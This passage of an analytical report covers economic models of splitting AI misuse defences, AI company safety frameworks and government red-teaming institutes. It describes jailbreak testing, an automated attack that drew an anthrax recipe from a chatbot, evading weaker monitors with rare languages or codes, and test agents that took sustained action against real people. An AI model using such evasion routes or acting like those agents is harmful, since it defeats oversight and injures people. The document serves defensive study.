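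| Plan | A | B | C | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 4.46 |
| In proportion to value | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4.50 |
| Equal shares | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.62 |
| Everything in A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10.91 |

The three plans that spread the effort differ by less than 4%. Mistakes about the harm values also add little to the loss. A defender who believed that a breach in A would cause 20 units of harm instead of 10 would have a loss of 4.59. So when returns diminish smoothly, a planner with only rough estimates can do nearly as well as one with perfect information. The defender should leave C out only if the budget is very small, below about 0.8 units here.

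The rule changes if a single attacker can read the plan and strike where it can still gain the most. The defender would then equalise the remaining losses, as in the security game, and spend 5.5, 2.9 and 1.6.

Channels also differ in how much a unit of effort achieves. Requests about biology are hard to judge, so a unit may achieve less in A than in B or C. The table shows how many of the 10 units A should get as effort there becomes less productive.

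| Productivity of effort in A | Best effort in A |
|---|---|
| Same as B and C | 4.4 |
| One-half | 5.0 |
| One-tenth | 5.2 |
| One-fiftieth | 1.7 |
| One-hundredth | 0 |

As returns on defending channel A fall, the defender at first compensates by putting more effort into A, but eventually does better to give up on A and protect the other channels. A planner who ranks channels only by exposure will miss this turning point.

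### How much to spend in total

So far the budget has been fixed. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how large it should be. Their model has one firm protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. If the firm spends nothing extra, an attack succeeds with probability *b* and the expected loss is *bL*, where *L* is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. If the firm spends an extra *z*, the probability of success falls to *S*(*z*).

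Gordon and Loeb assumed that an invulnerable system stays invulnerable, that spending nothing changes nothing, and that each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before without ever removing it completely. The firm chooses *z* to maximise

$$[\,b-S(z)\,]\,L-z$$

and the best amount, *z*\*, satisfies

$$-S'(z^*)\,L=1,$$

which means that the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. To go further they needed particular functions, and they chose two classes:

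$$S_1(z)=\frac{b}{(\alpha z+1)^{\beta}},\qquad S_2(z)=b^{\,\alpha z+1}$$

where *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is. In both classes, the firm should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss.

The second class shows where the number comes from. Each dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so *S*<sub>2</sub> can also take the form *be*<sup>−*az*</sup>, with *a* = *α* ln(1/*b*). The condition for the last dollar becomes *abLe*<sup>−*az*</sup> = 1, so *z*\* = ln(*abL*)/*a*. Dividing by the expected loss gives

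$$\frac{z^*}{bL}=\frac{\ln M}{M},\qquad M=abL.$$

This fraction peaks at 1/*e*, or 36.8%, when *M* equals *e* (about 2.718). In the first class with *β* = 1, the largest possible share is 25%.

The percentage applies to the expected loss, which can be far smaller than the damage from a breach. A firm with a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $100,000 and should spend at most about $37,000.

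The function in the three-channel example, value divided by 1 plus effort, belongs to the first class with *α* and *β* both equal to 1. If a unit of effort counts the same as a unit of harm, the best amounts are 2.2 units in A, 1.4 in B and 1 in C. The total is 4.6 units, or 23% of the 20 units at stake. Effort and remaining harm then add up to 12.2, compared with 14.5 for a defender who uses all 10 units and 20 for one who uses none. The square-root rule is a good way to divide a budget, but it can't be used to tell whether the budget is too large.

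Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information doesn't always deserve the most money. In one example from the second class, with *L* at $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if the probability of a breach is below roughly 10%, because there is little to gain, or above roughly 70%, because each dollar barely helps. They give the example of a planned sale of a business unit, which so many people could leak that monitoring them all would cost too much.

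### Where the 37% rule fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every function that meets their assumptions. Willemson showed that it does not in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, which looks at threats that enough money can remove. Suppose the expected loss is 100, spending 100 would end the threat, and spending *z* leaves a fraction (1 − *z*/100)² of the risk. The firm should spend 50, which leaves a quarter of the risk and a total cost of 75. Willemson also constructed functions that meet all the original assumptions and make the best amount arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss. If the function may be slightly less smooth, the best amount can approach 100%.

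The rule does hold for a broad family of functions. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, report later proofs that the limit applies whenever the function is *log-convex*, meaning that no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. In Willemson's example, the percentage rises as the firm gets closer to ending the threat.

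A classifier probably fits the rule if each round of improvement catches a similar or shrinking share of the requests that still get through. Screening orders for synthetic DNA may not, because buyers can still turn to the few suppliers who don't screen, and the largest gain can come from the last suppliers to join. For a project like that, spending a third of what full coverage would take may be the worst choice.

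Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets, because they assumed a firm that cares only about its average loss. Anyone who especially fears disaster would spend more, so the 37% limit can't be used to decide how much to spend against a pandemic pathogen. The model also assumes that spending does not change how often anyone attacks. The firm counts only its own losses, so for AI-assisted fraud the limit could be far below what the public would want. Finally, the model treats everything as happening at once, while *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lets the firm adjust its spending over time as attacks arrive in bursts.

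### Finding weaknesses and closing them

Equal marginal returns should also guide the split within a channel between red-teaming, safeguards and monitoring. But these kinds of effort depend on one another. Red-teaming prevents misuse only if someone repairs the weaknesses it finds, and the repair team needs those findings to know what to fix.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model this cycle. A weakness is one input, such as a prompt or a conversation together with the documents and tools around it, that gets the AI system to do something harmful. There are *N* weaknesses at the start. In each round the defender tests the system and repairs what it finds. Majumdar and Chavan assume that:

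1. every weakness still open has at least a probability *ε* of discovery in each round, whatever has happened before;
2. the defender repairs each discovered weakness by the next round;
3. later updates never undo a repair.

One weakness then survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The chance that at least one of them survives can't exceed the sum of these probabilities, so

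$$\Pr(\text{a weakness remains after } t \text{ rounds})\le N(1-\varepsilon)^t.$$

With 1,000 weaknesses and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, the bound falls below 5% after 986 rounds. The paper's simpler formula, ln(*N*/0.05)/*ε*, gives a slightly more cautious 991 rounds. The table uses the simpler formula to show what matters most.

| Case | Rounds for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 weaknesses, 1% chance of finding each | 991 |
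| 10,000 weaknesses, 1% chance | 1,221 |
| 1,000 weaknesses, 0.5% chance | 1,981 |
| 1,000 weaknesses, 1% chance, but half of repairs fail | 1,981 |
| 999 weaknesses with a 1% chance and one with 0.1% | about 3,000 |

Having ten times as many weaknesses adds less than a quarter to the time needed to find them all, while a single hard-to-find weakness triples it. A red team therefore gains more from new testing methods than from repeating tests that already find the common failures. Suppose an automated tool never finds a certain weakness, and human testers find it in 5% of the rounds they work. If they work one round in ten, the overall chance of finding it is 0.5% per round. If the company drops the human testers to save money, that chance falls to zero and the red team will never find the weakness.

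Better repairs can save even more time than better searching. In another of their examples, each round tests one of 1,000 attacks, picked at random. If each repair closes only the attack found, closing all 1,000 takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair closes a whole family, it takes about 29. A company that blocks the exact wording of each jailbreak is in the first case. Time spent finding and fixing the cause of a jailbreak may be worth more than many further rounds of testing.

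### New weaknesses and repairs that do not last

The guarantee covers a fixed list of weaknesses, but AI systems keep changing. Longer conversations allow attacks that don't fit into shorter ones, and each new tool gives attackers another way in. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the list grows without end, the defender still closes every particular weakness eventually, but some weakness may be open at any given moment. If one new weakness appears each round and the defender has a 1% chance per round of finding each open one, about 100 are open at any time, however long the testing goes on, and an attacker needs only one.

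Repairs can also come undone, since further training can weaken a model's earlier training to refuse. If each repaired weakness has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reopening in each round, and each open one has a 1% chance of being discovered, about 91 of 1,000 weaknesses would be open in the long run. To guard against this, Majumdar and Chavan propose that the defender keep every confirmed attack, along with ordinary requests that the system should answer, and test each update against both. Without the ordinary requests, a filter that blocked everything would pass.

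Incident reports count as discoveries in the model because they also lead to repairs. But an incident report comes after someone has been harmed, which is far harder to accept in biology than in fraud.

### Preventing breaches or shortening them

Majumdar and Chavan then add an attacker who also searches, so the two sides race to find each weakness. If the attacker searches at rate *s* and the defender at rate *m*, the attacker finds it first with probability *s*/(*s* + *m*), which is Tullock's function with *k* = 1. The defender's monitoring and response end a breach at rate *μ*, so it lasts 1/*μ* on average. The defender chooses *m* and *μ*, and the attacker sees both before choosing *s*.

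A little searching raises the chance of a breach in proportion to 1/*m*, and a breach is worth more to the attacker the longer it lasts, in proportion to 1/*μ*. The attacker therefore gives up when the product *mμ* is large enough:

$$m\mu\ge\theta$$

Here *θ* is the attacker's gain per unit of time inside the system, multiplied by how productive its searching is and divided by what searching costs. Below this threshold, the attacker searches and a breach happens with probability

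$$1-\sqrt{m\mu/\theta}.$$

Fast response prevents breaches as well as shortening them, because an attacker who expects to lose access within the hour has less reason to look for a way in.

Whether the defender should pay for deterrence depends on prices. Majumdar and Chavan use an example with made-up numbers in which *θ* is 4, both rates start at 1, and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that a breach lasts. The table applies their formulas to different prices for raising each rate by one unit. The last column averages over all cases, including those without a breach.

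| Price of testing | Price of faster response | What the defender funds | Chance of a breach | Average time breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Neither | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 6 | Testing only | 33% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | Response only | 36% | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Both | 33% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 2 | Both, enough to deter the attacker | 0% | 0 |

At the starting rates, an extra unit of testing saves 2 and an extra unit of response saves 6, so the defender buys neither if each costs at least as much as it saves. It buys full deterrence if a unit of testing costs no more than 1 or a unit of response costs no more than 0.25. Between these limits, it buys one or both and accepts that some attacks will succeed.

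In the middle range, the number of breaches can be a poor measure of progress. Suppose the price of testing is 1.5 and the price of response falls from 3 to 2. The defender buys more response and cuts testing from 1.33 to 1.09. The frequency of breaches stays at one in three, but the average time breached drops from 0.25 to 0.20.

Cheaper attacks also change the split. With prices of 0.6 for testing and 1.2 for response, the starting defences are enough to deter an attacker whose search costs 4 or more per unit. When search costs between 0.6 and 4, the defender spends enough extra to deter the attacker. At 0.25, the defender funds both activities but doesn't deter the attacker, and a breach happens 58% of the time. At 0.125, the defender stops paying for extra testing and puts everything into response. The model therefore supports moving money towards response if AI tools make searching for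 weaknesses much cheaper and the price of testing stays the same, though AI tools may lower that price too.

All this assumes that harm builds up for as long as the breach lasts. That fits a scam account that keeps deceiving people until someone bans it, or an intruder moving slowly through a company's network. It doesn't fit an intruder who copies a whole database in the first ten minutes. It also doesn't fit a chatbot that has already explained a dangerous laboratory method, because banning the user won't take the explanation back.

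### An argument for cutting detection to zero

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study harm of this irreversible kind. The two Federal Reserve researchers write about AI agents in finance, where a payment may be impossible to recall. In their model, the defender divides a budget *B* between detection, *D*, and prevention, which gets the rest. Prevention means removing the ability to do the damage at all, for example by withholding from an AI agent the authority to make large payments. The total risk is

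$$b_0e^{-D}+\lambda(1+\delta D)\,e^{-2(B-D)}.$$

The first term is reversible harm, which detection reduces. The second is irreversible harm, which only prevention reduces. It grows with *λ*, the attacker's capability. It also grows with detection, because attackers move towards actions that monitors can't catch, and *δ* measures how strongly they do so. Nagaraj and Lee prove that the defender should spend nothing on detection once *λ* reaches

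$$\lambda^*=\frac{b_0\,e^{2B}}{2+\delta}.$$

When *B*, *b*<sub>0</sub> and *δ* are all 1, the defender should put about a quarter of its budget into detection at *λ* = 1 and none once *λ* exceeds 2.46. This threshold is much higher for defenders with larger budgets, rising to 18.2 when the budget doubles.

The result assumes that detection never stops an irreversible action, which Nagaraj and Lee state as an axiom. They also assume that the attacker has a fixed amount of effort and redirects it instead of giving up. In their example, the attacker starts with 14% of its effort in the undetectable channel and moves nearly all of it there as detection spending grows. The theorem does not depend on redirection, because money spent on detection is taken from prevention. With *δ* = 0 there is still a threshold, at 3.7. Nagaraj and Lee say the numbers are illustrative.

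AI companies should be slow to apply this to monitoring. The harm from a released pathogen is irreversible, but preparation can take months, and a monitor that notices a user's questions in the first week may stop the attempt. Detection would then reduce irreversible harm, contrary to the axiom. The model also leaves out how monitoring helps later safeguards. The axiom fits cases where a single exchange completes the harmful act, such as an answer that supplies the one missing detail. In those cases, a classifier that blocks the answer is worth more than an analyst who reads it the next morning.

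### Giving defenders the model first

A company that builds a new model can also help defenders by giving them access before everyone else. The cost to the company is more in lost sales than in staff time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for software flaws. The company first decides how many weeks to keep the model from the public, and defenders and attackers then race to find the same flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install everywhere. An attacker only has to find the flaw, either independently or by working backwards from the published patch, and write a program that exploits it.

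Each step succeeds in a given week with a probability that depends on the AI model in use. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the researchers had a panel of five AI-simulated security experts estimate them from test results. The table shows how long each side takes on average, calculated from the panel's average estimates. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners before any public release, and Claude Opus 4.6 is the model before it.

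| Models in use | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender releases a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides use GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both use Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both use Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender uses Mythos Preview, attacker Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

On these estimates, better AI models speed up both sides but help the attacker more, so the defender starts ahead but falls behind. In the full model, moving both sides together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's losses almost unchanged. Giving the defender Mythos Preview first brings the frequency back to 0.27 and cuts the defender's losses by about a quarter.

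The best head start in this case is 24 weeks. By the principle of equal marginal returns, the company extends it until another week would cost more in delayed release than it saves in prevented harm. Landolt and colleagues also redrew the panel's estimates at random 150 times for each of four successive model releases, and some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. The finding that defenders should go first is therefore much firmer than the 24-week figure, which depends on the cost of delay. The researchers could not take that cost from data, so they set it at a level where an intermediate head start is best. With one flaw to race for instead of two, the best head start falls to 12 weeks.

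Some practical evidence suggests that early access helps. Before the public could use Mythos Preview, Mozilla used it to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This count doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers would have found.

Early access is most useful where the people at risk can use the model to protect themselves, as software companies can. Elderly victims of romance scams can't, though their banks might be able to use it to protect them. In biology, a new vaccine would take far longer than 24 weeks.

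The model also assumes that attackers stay a full generation behind until the public release. A leak or a comparable AI model from another company would end the head start early. AISI estimates that open models catch up in hacking after four to seven months, so 24 weeks is close to the longest head start that one company can give by itself.

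## How AI companies and governments divide their effort

An AI company's safety framework is the most visible sign of how it divides its effort. This public document names the dangers the company will add protections against. Each channel in the framework gets its own tests and safeguards before a new model is released, while other channels depend on the company's ordinary usage rules and the staff who enforce them. Outside testers measure how well the safeguards work in each channel, and governments publish some figures on spending and staffing.

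### Which channels have a danger threshold

Frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*. A company describes an ability a model might have, such as helping a person with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon, and tests new models for it. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had reached it. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level on its scale.

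Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's own policy, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic also wrote a second document, which it calls a compliance framework, when the Californian law took effect in January 2026, and it keeps the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as its voluntary policy.

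| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | Three tiers | One critical level and a lower "tracked" level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | In the compliance framework only | Named, but safeguards centre on biology and chemistry | Same levels as chemical and biological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Tiers in the compliance framework only | Three tiers | One critical level |
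| Influence operations | No threshold | Named as a risk, without tiers | One critical level, marked exploratory |
| Fraud | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| What a threshold triggers | Classifiers, vetted access, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level | Refusal training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification, bug bounties and a written safety case |
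| Left to ordinary rules of use | Influence, fraud | Fraud, and most work on influence | Fraud |

Fraud is missing from all three columns because the frameworks deal with catastrophes. OpenAI counts a single incident as severe if it kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of losses. A scam network that took $10,000 from each victim would need 100,000 victims to reach that sum, and the losses would come one victim at a time. Stopping scammers therefore falls to investigators like those who banned the Cambodian network.

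Anthropic and Google give biological and chemical weapons the most elaborate treatment. Anthropic's first threshold concerns people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. Its second concerns a well-funded team trying to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's. A model crosses the second threshold if it can replace an expert the team would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred people worldwide. In April 2026 Google added its lower, tracked level, which covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Biological and chemical weapons are the only misuse channel with such a level.

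OpenAI gives hacking and weapons three tiers each. Among weapons, it tests biological abilities first because biological attacks could do the most harm. It gives nuclear weapons less attention because building them requires fissile material and special equipment, much of the knowledge is secret, and nobody can fully study the problem outside classified settings.

The companies also measure a model's help against different starting points. In its threshold for helping novices make known weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Those models already gave some help, so a new model has to add more to cross the threshold.

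### Effort without a threshold

A company can put a lot of effort into a channel that has no threshold. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets no threshold for hacking. Yet in April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

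Anthropic has since drafted a scale for ranking jailbreaks that get its models to help with hacking. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a jailbreak ranks as severe only when it gives attackers help that they can't easily get elsewhere, or saves them a lot of skill, time or money. The example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A model that found the flaw before its disclosure would have helped attackers greatly, but finding it now gives them nothing because ordinary scanners can do the same. A repair team can use such a scale to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and the order changes as public tools improve.

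The Chinese company Moonshot, which can't monitor copies of its open-weight models, put effort into the same channel at the training stage by removing cyberattack material from the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a test of this method on open-weight protein models. The institute found that filtering the data was effective and left other abilities intact, but that users might be able to undo it with further training.

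### Influence operations, dropped and added

Companies disagree most about influence. In December 2023 OpenAI published a trial version of its framework that tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons, model autonomy and persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported the first revision in April 2025. The new version tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, but no longer tracks persuasion.

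OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains how the company chooses which risks to track. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that it did not exist before the AI ability. The harm must also be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Influence operations fit this last condition poorly because they usually take months and others can expose them along the way, as OpenAI did with the fake research centre in Latin America.

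Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a category for "harmful manipulation", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The category covers people who use a highly persuasive model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Axios that it had built a new set of tests for this ability. Google kept the category in the April 2026 version of its risk document, but still calls it exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

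OpenAI then had to return to harmful manipulation because the EU code of practice lists it among its main risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on it, but the section has no tiers. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of the other risks before release, but says its method for this one is at an early stage. It prefers to rely on monitoring after release. A practical reason is that a laboratory test can measure whether a chatbot changes a volunteer's mind, but an influence operation also needs accounts, an audience and a way to spread its material, which become visible only once the operation is running.

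Anthropic does not mention influence in its voluntary policy or list it among the risks for its compliance framework. It leaves harms below the catastrophic level to its usage rules and its research on how AI affects society.

### What a threshold sets in motion

The effort that follows a threshold goes into several kinds of safeguard at once. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey that the research nonprofit GovAI published in August 2026, describes five practices. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data and later train the model to behave safely. Once the model is deployed, they monitor its use and control who has access. They also test the model before release, which helps them decide whether and how to release it and design the other safeguards. The survey concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks by non-state groups, so it leaves out most fraud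 and influence operations.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, drew similar boundaries a year earlier. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously.

Anthropic described how such layers fit together in 2024, when it was still planning its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. Anthropic (2026), a history of the policy's versions, sets out four of them:

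1. Access controls give most users the standard safeguards and loosen them for vetted partners with a beneficial purpose.
2. Classifiers check requests and replies in real time and can stop a reply partway through.
3. Slower classifiers examine conversations afterwards, when they can take more time without delaying the user.
4. A response team looks for successful jailbreaks, repairs the weakness and retrains the classifiers.

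The third layer also shows how a company can limit its computing bill. In Anthropic's example, a small, cheap model scans everything, and a stronger one checks only suspicious conversations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the small model uses 1 unit of computing per conversation and the strong one uses 20. If the small model passes on 2% of conversations, average use is 1.4 units per conversation, compared with 20 if the strong model checked everything. However, the strong model never checks conversations that the small one classified as harmless.

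By 2026 Anthropic had replaced the plan with a commitment. For known chemical and biological weapons, it promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which apply a written set of rules. For novel weapons, it promises protection at least as strong over a wider range of uses. It also plans to work out which routes to such a weapon are most worrying and advise policymakers on detecting them early, so part of its effort in this channel goes to work outside its own products.

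Companies also have to protect the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without safeguards. Google recommends a security level for each danger, using a scale from the research organisation RAND on which higher numbers mean stronger protection.

| Danger | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defence against an attack is difficult, but the groups that would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal a model |
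| Cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation can limit the harm |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | Harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | 3 | A thief could use it to build more powerful models |
| AI that fully automates AI research | 4 | A thief could soon reach abilities beyond all the other levels |

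The three misuse channels get the same level of protection for different reasons. Google recommends its strongest protection against theft for models that can do AI research. AI research is not a misuse channel, but a stolen model capable of it could later help with any of the three.

### Safeguards that depend on what competitors do

Google and Anthropic both take other companies into account. When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it considers whether another public model already has the same ability with weaker safeguards. If one does, Google judges that its own release adds little risk. One company's poorly guarded model can therefore lower the level of protection that another considers adequate. Google also says that some of its measures will have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

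Anthropic changed its policy for a similar reason in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risks from its own models at an acceptable level whatever others did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful company paused, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates measures that Anthropic plans to take in any case from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. As an exception, it promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

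This change affects the chemical and biological thresholds less. Anthropic expects to continuously meet the recommendation it makes to the industry for known weapons, but it gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

### What companies disclose about resources

Frameworks describe duties, which are hard to convert into staff or money. Anthropic requires an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to ensure that the policy gets "sufficient resources", but doesn't specify an amount. Anthropic and Google both list bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, among their safeguards, but their frameworks don't state how much they pay or how they divide the money among channels. The frameworks also don't state how much computing power classifiers use or how many hours testers spend on biology compared with hacking.

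Misuse prevention also competes for staff with other safety work. Anthropic publishes a roadmap with goals in four areas: security against theft and sabotage, safeguards against misuse, alignment of the models, and policy. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of the goals by launching ambitious research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping users' data could improve the safeguards. That report concerns misuse directly, because a monitoring team can't look for patterns in conversations that the company has already deleted.

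Anthropic aims to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. This commitment is measurable, though it belongs to the company's threshold for automated AI research. It requires no particular budget, but it ties the team's size and skill to a standard that outsiders set.

### Evidence from attacks on safeguards

Tests by outsiders give indirect evidence of where the effort goes. The UK AI Security Institute has its experts attack AI systems and records how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert used a publicly known weakness to get answers to requests about biological misuse within 10 minutes. On the second, experts needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. Once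 found, both attacks worked about equally well.

Other channels had much weaker protection. The same month, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that experts took about 5 hours to get through the safeguards on biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found gaps within single categories, where a model answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

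Stronger models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. The institute plotted models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, because an attacker can get past a weaker monitoring model by using a rare language or a code that only the more capable model understands.

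The UK AI Security Institute attributes the gaps mainly to how much effort companies spend building, testing and deploying their defences. Companies also choose which systems get their best safeguards, and some safeguards cover only one category. A monitor trained to recognise pathogen questions will not catch a request for malicious software. The institute adds that categories with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend. A company that blocks every question about software flaws will also block many honest security teams.

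These explanations limit what anyone can infer from the times. If a team of ten can make biological safeguards last five hours but hacking safeguards only one, the difference in times doesn't reflect a difference in staffing. The times are also for experts, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer. A long time to a jailbreak also doesn't establish that the answers would have helped the novice do harm.

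The 2025 figures are out of date, and newer ones suggest that protection has spread to hacking. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Getting past the better biological safeguards took about as long a year or so earlier, although the systems and requests differ. Two months later, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported tests covering hacking as well as chemical and biological attacks, which found no universal jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000 on the two best-protected of four models.

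Attackers' tools have improved too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute presented an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts use a program to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot that had refused to help make anthrax, and the chatbot eventually gave them a recipe. When a program automates most of an attack, expert hours become a poorer measure of the resources it requires.

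### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the largest government programmes for testing AI. The New York Times puts its funding at £360 million (about $480 million) and its staff at roughly 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies. The institute's ability to add testers in any channel therefore depends both on its budget and on finding people willing to take a large pay cut.

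The UK AI Security Institute focuses mainly on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, a list closer to Google's than to Anthropic's. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 leading systems. It also studies whether models could escape human control, and it funds outside research on alignment through a programme that had attracted £27 million from the institute and its partners by February 2026.

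The UK AI Security Institute's list of publications gives a rough idea of how it divides its public work. Of about 40 posts between February and late October 2026, eight are mainly about hacking ability or cyber defence. Two deal with chemistry and biology, two with human influence and one with fraud. Most of the rest concern the behaviour of AI agents, methods of testing, or agreements with companies and other governments. The count doesn't show how staff spend their time, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. It is probably least willing to publish findings about biological weapons.

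The institute's work on fraud includes a method for measuring how much text-based models help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime. The institute has also used large experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, to study how AI persuades people. Government testers thus examine fraud and persuasion, two channels for which most company frameworks have no working threshold.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, and several of its teams spent the following weeks tightening security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. This diverted effort from measuring the hacking channel to making the tests safe.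 *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published by the institute, announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

The institute has no power to regulate. It reports weaknesses to the companies, which try to repair them and report back. It also gets no information about how companies train their best models.

### The United States and the European Union

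The American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller. The New York Times reports that it will receive about $10 million in 2026. The British £360 million probably covers several years, so the two sums aren't comparable as they stand. If it covers the institute's first three years, Britain has spent about $160 million a year, sixteen times CAISI's 2026 funding. The two organisations share some work, and they tested Kimi K3's hacking ability together. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes.

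The EU divides effort by telling companies which risks they must examine. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, shows what a framework based on the EU code of practice could look like. It lists four risks that a company always has to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company also looks for other risks and weighs how severe they would be and how far they could spread. Fraud is not one of the four, so the company assesses it only if it decides that its model makes the risk large enough.

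METR's draft also shows how a company could turn a named risk into specific safeguards. In its example, a model crosses the hacking threshold when it succeeds half the time on problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security strong enough to stop most thieves from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company would need to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities. The code doesn't prescribe these particular thresholds, and METR warns that the measures may not be enough.

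In 2026, the U.S. government began seeking access to AI models before their release. The New York Times reported in May that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models that resembled the British approach. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order ruled out a licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

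The Information reported in November that officials would not disclose details of the government's AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how the government divides its pre-release testing among hacking, biology and the other channels.

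## Evidence on how attackers and defenders behave

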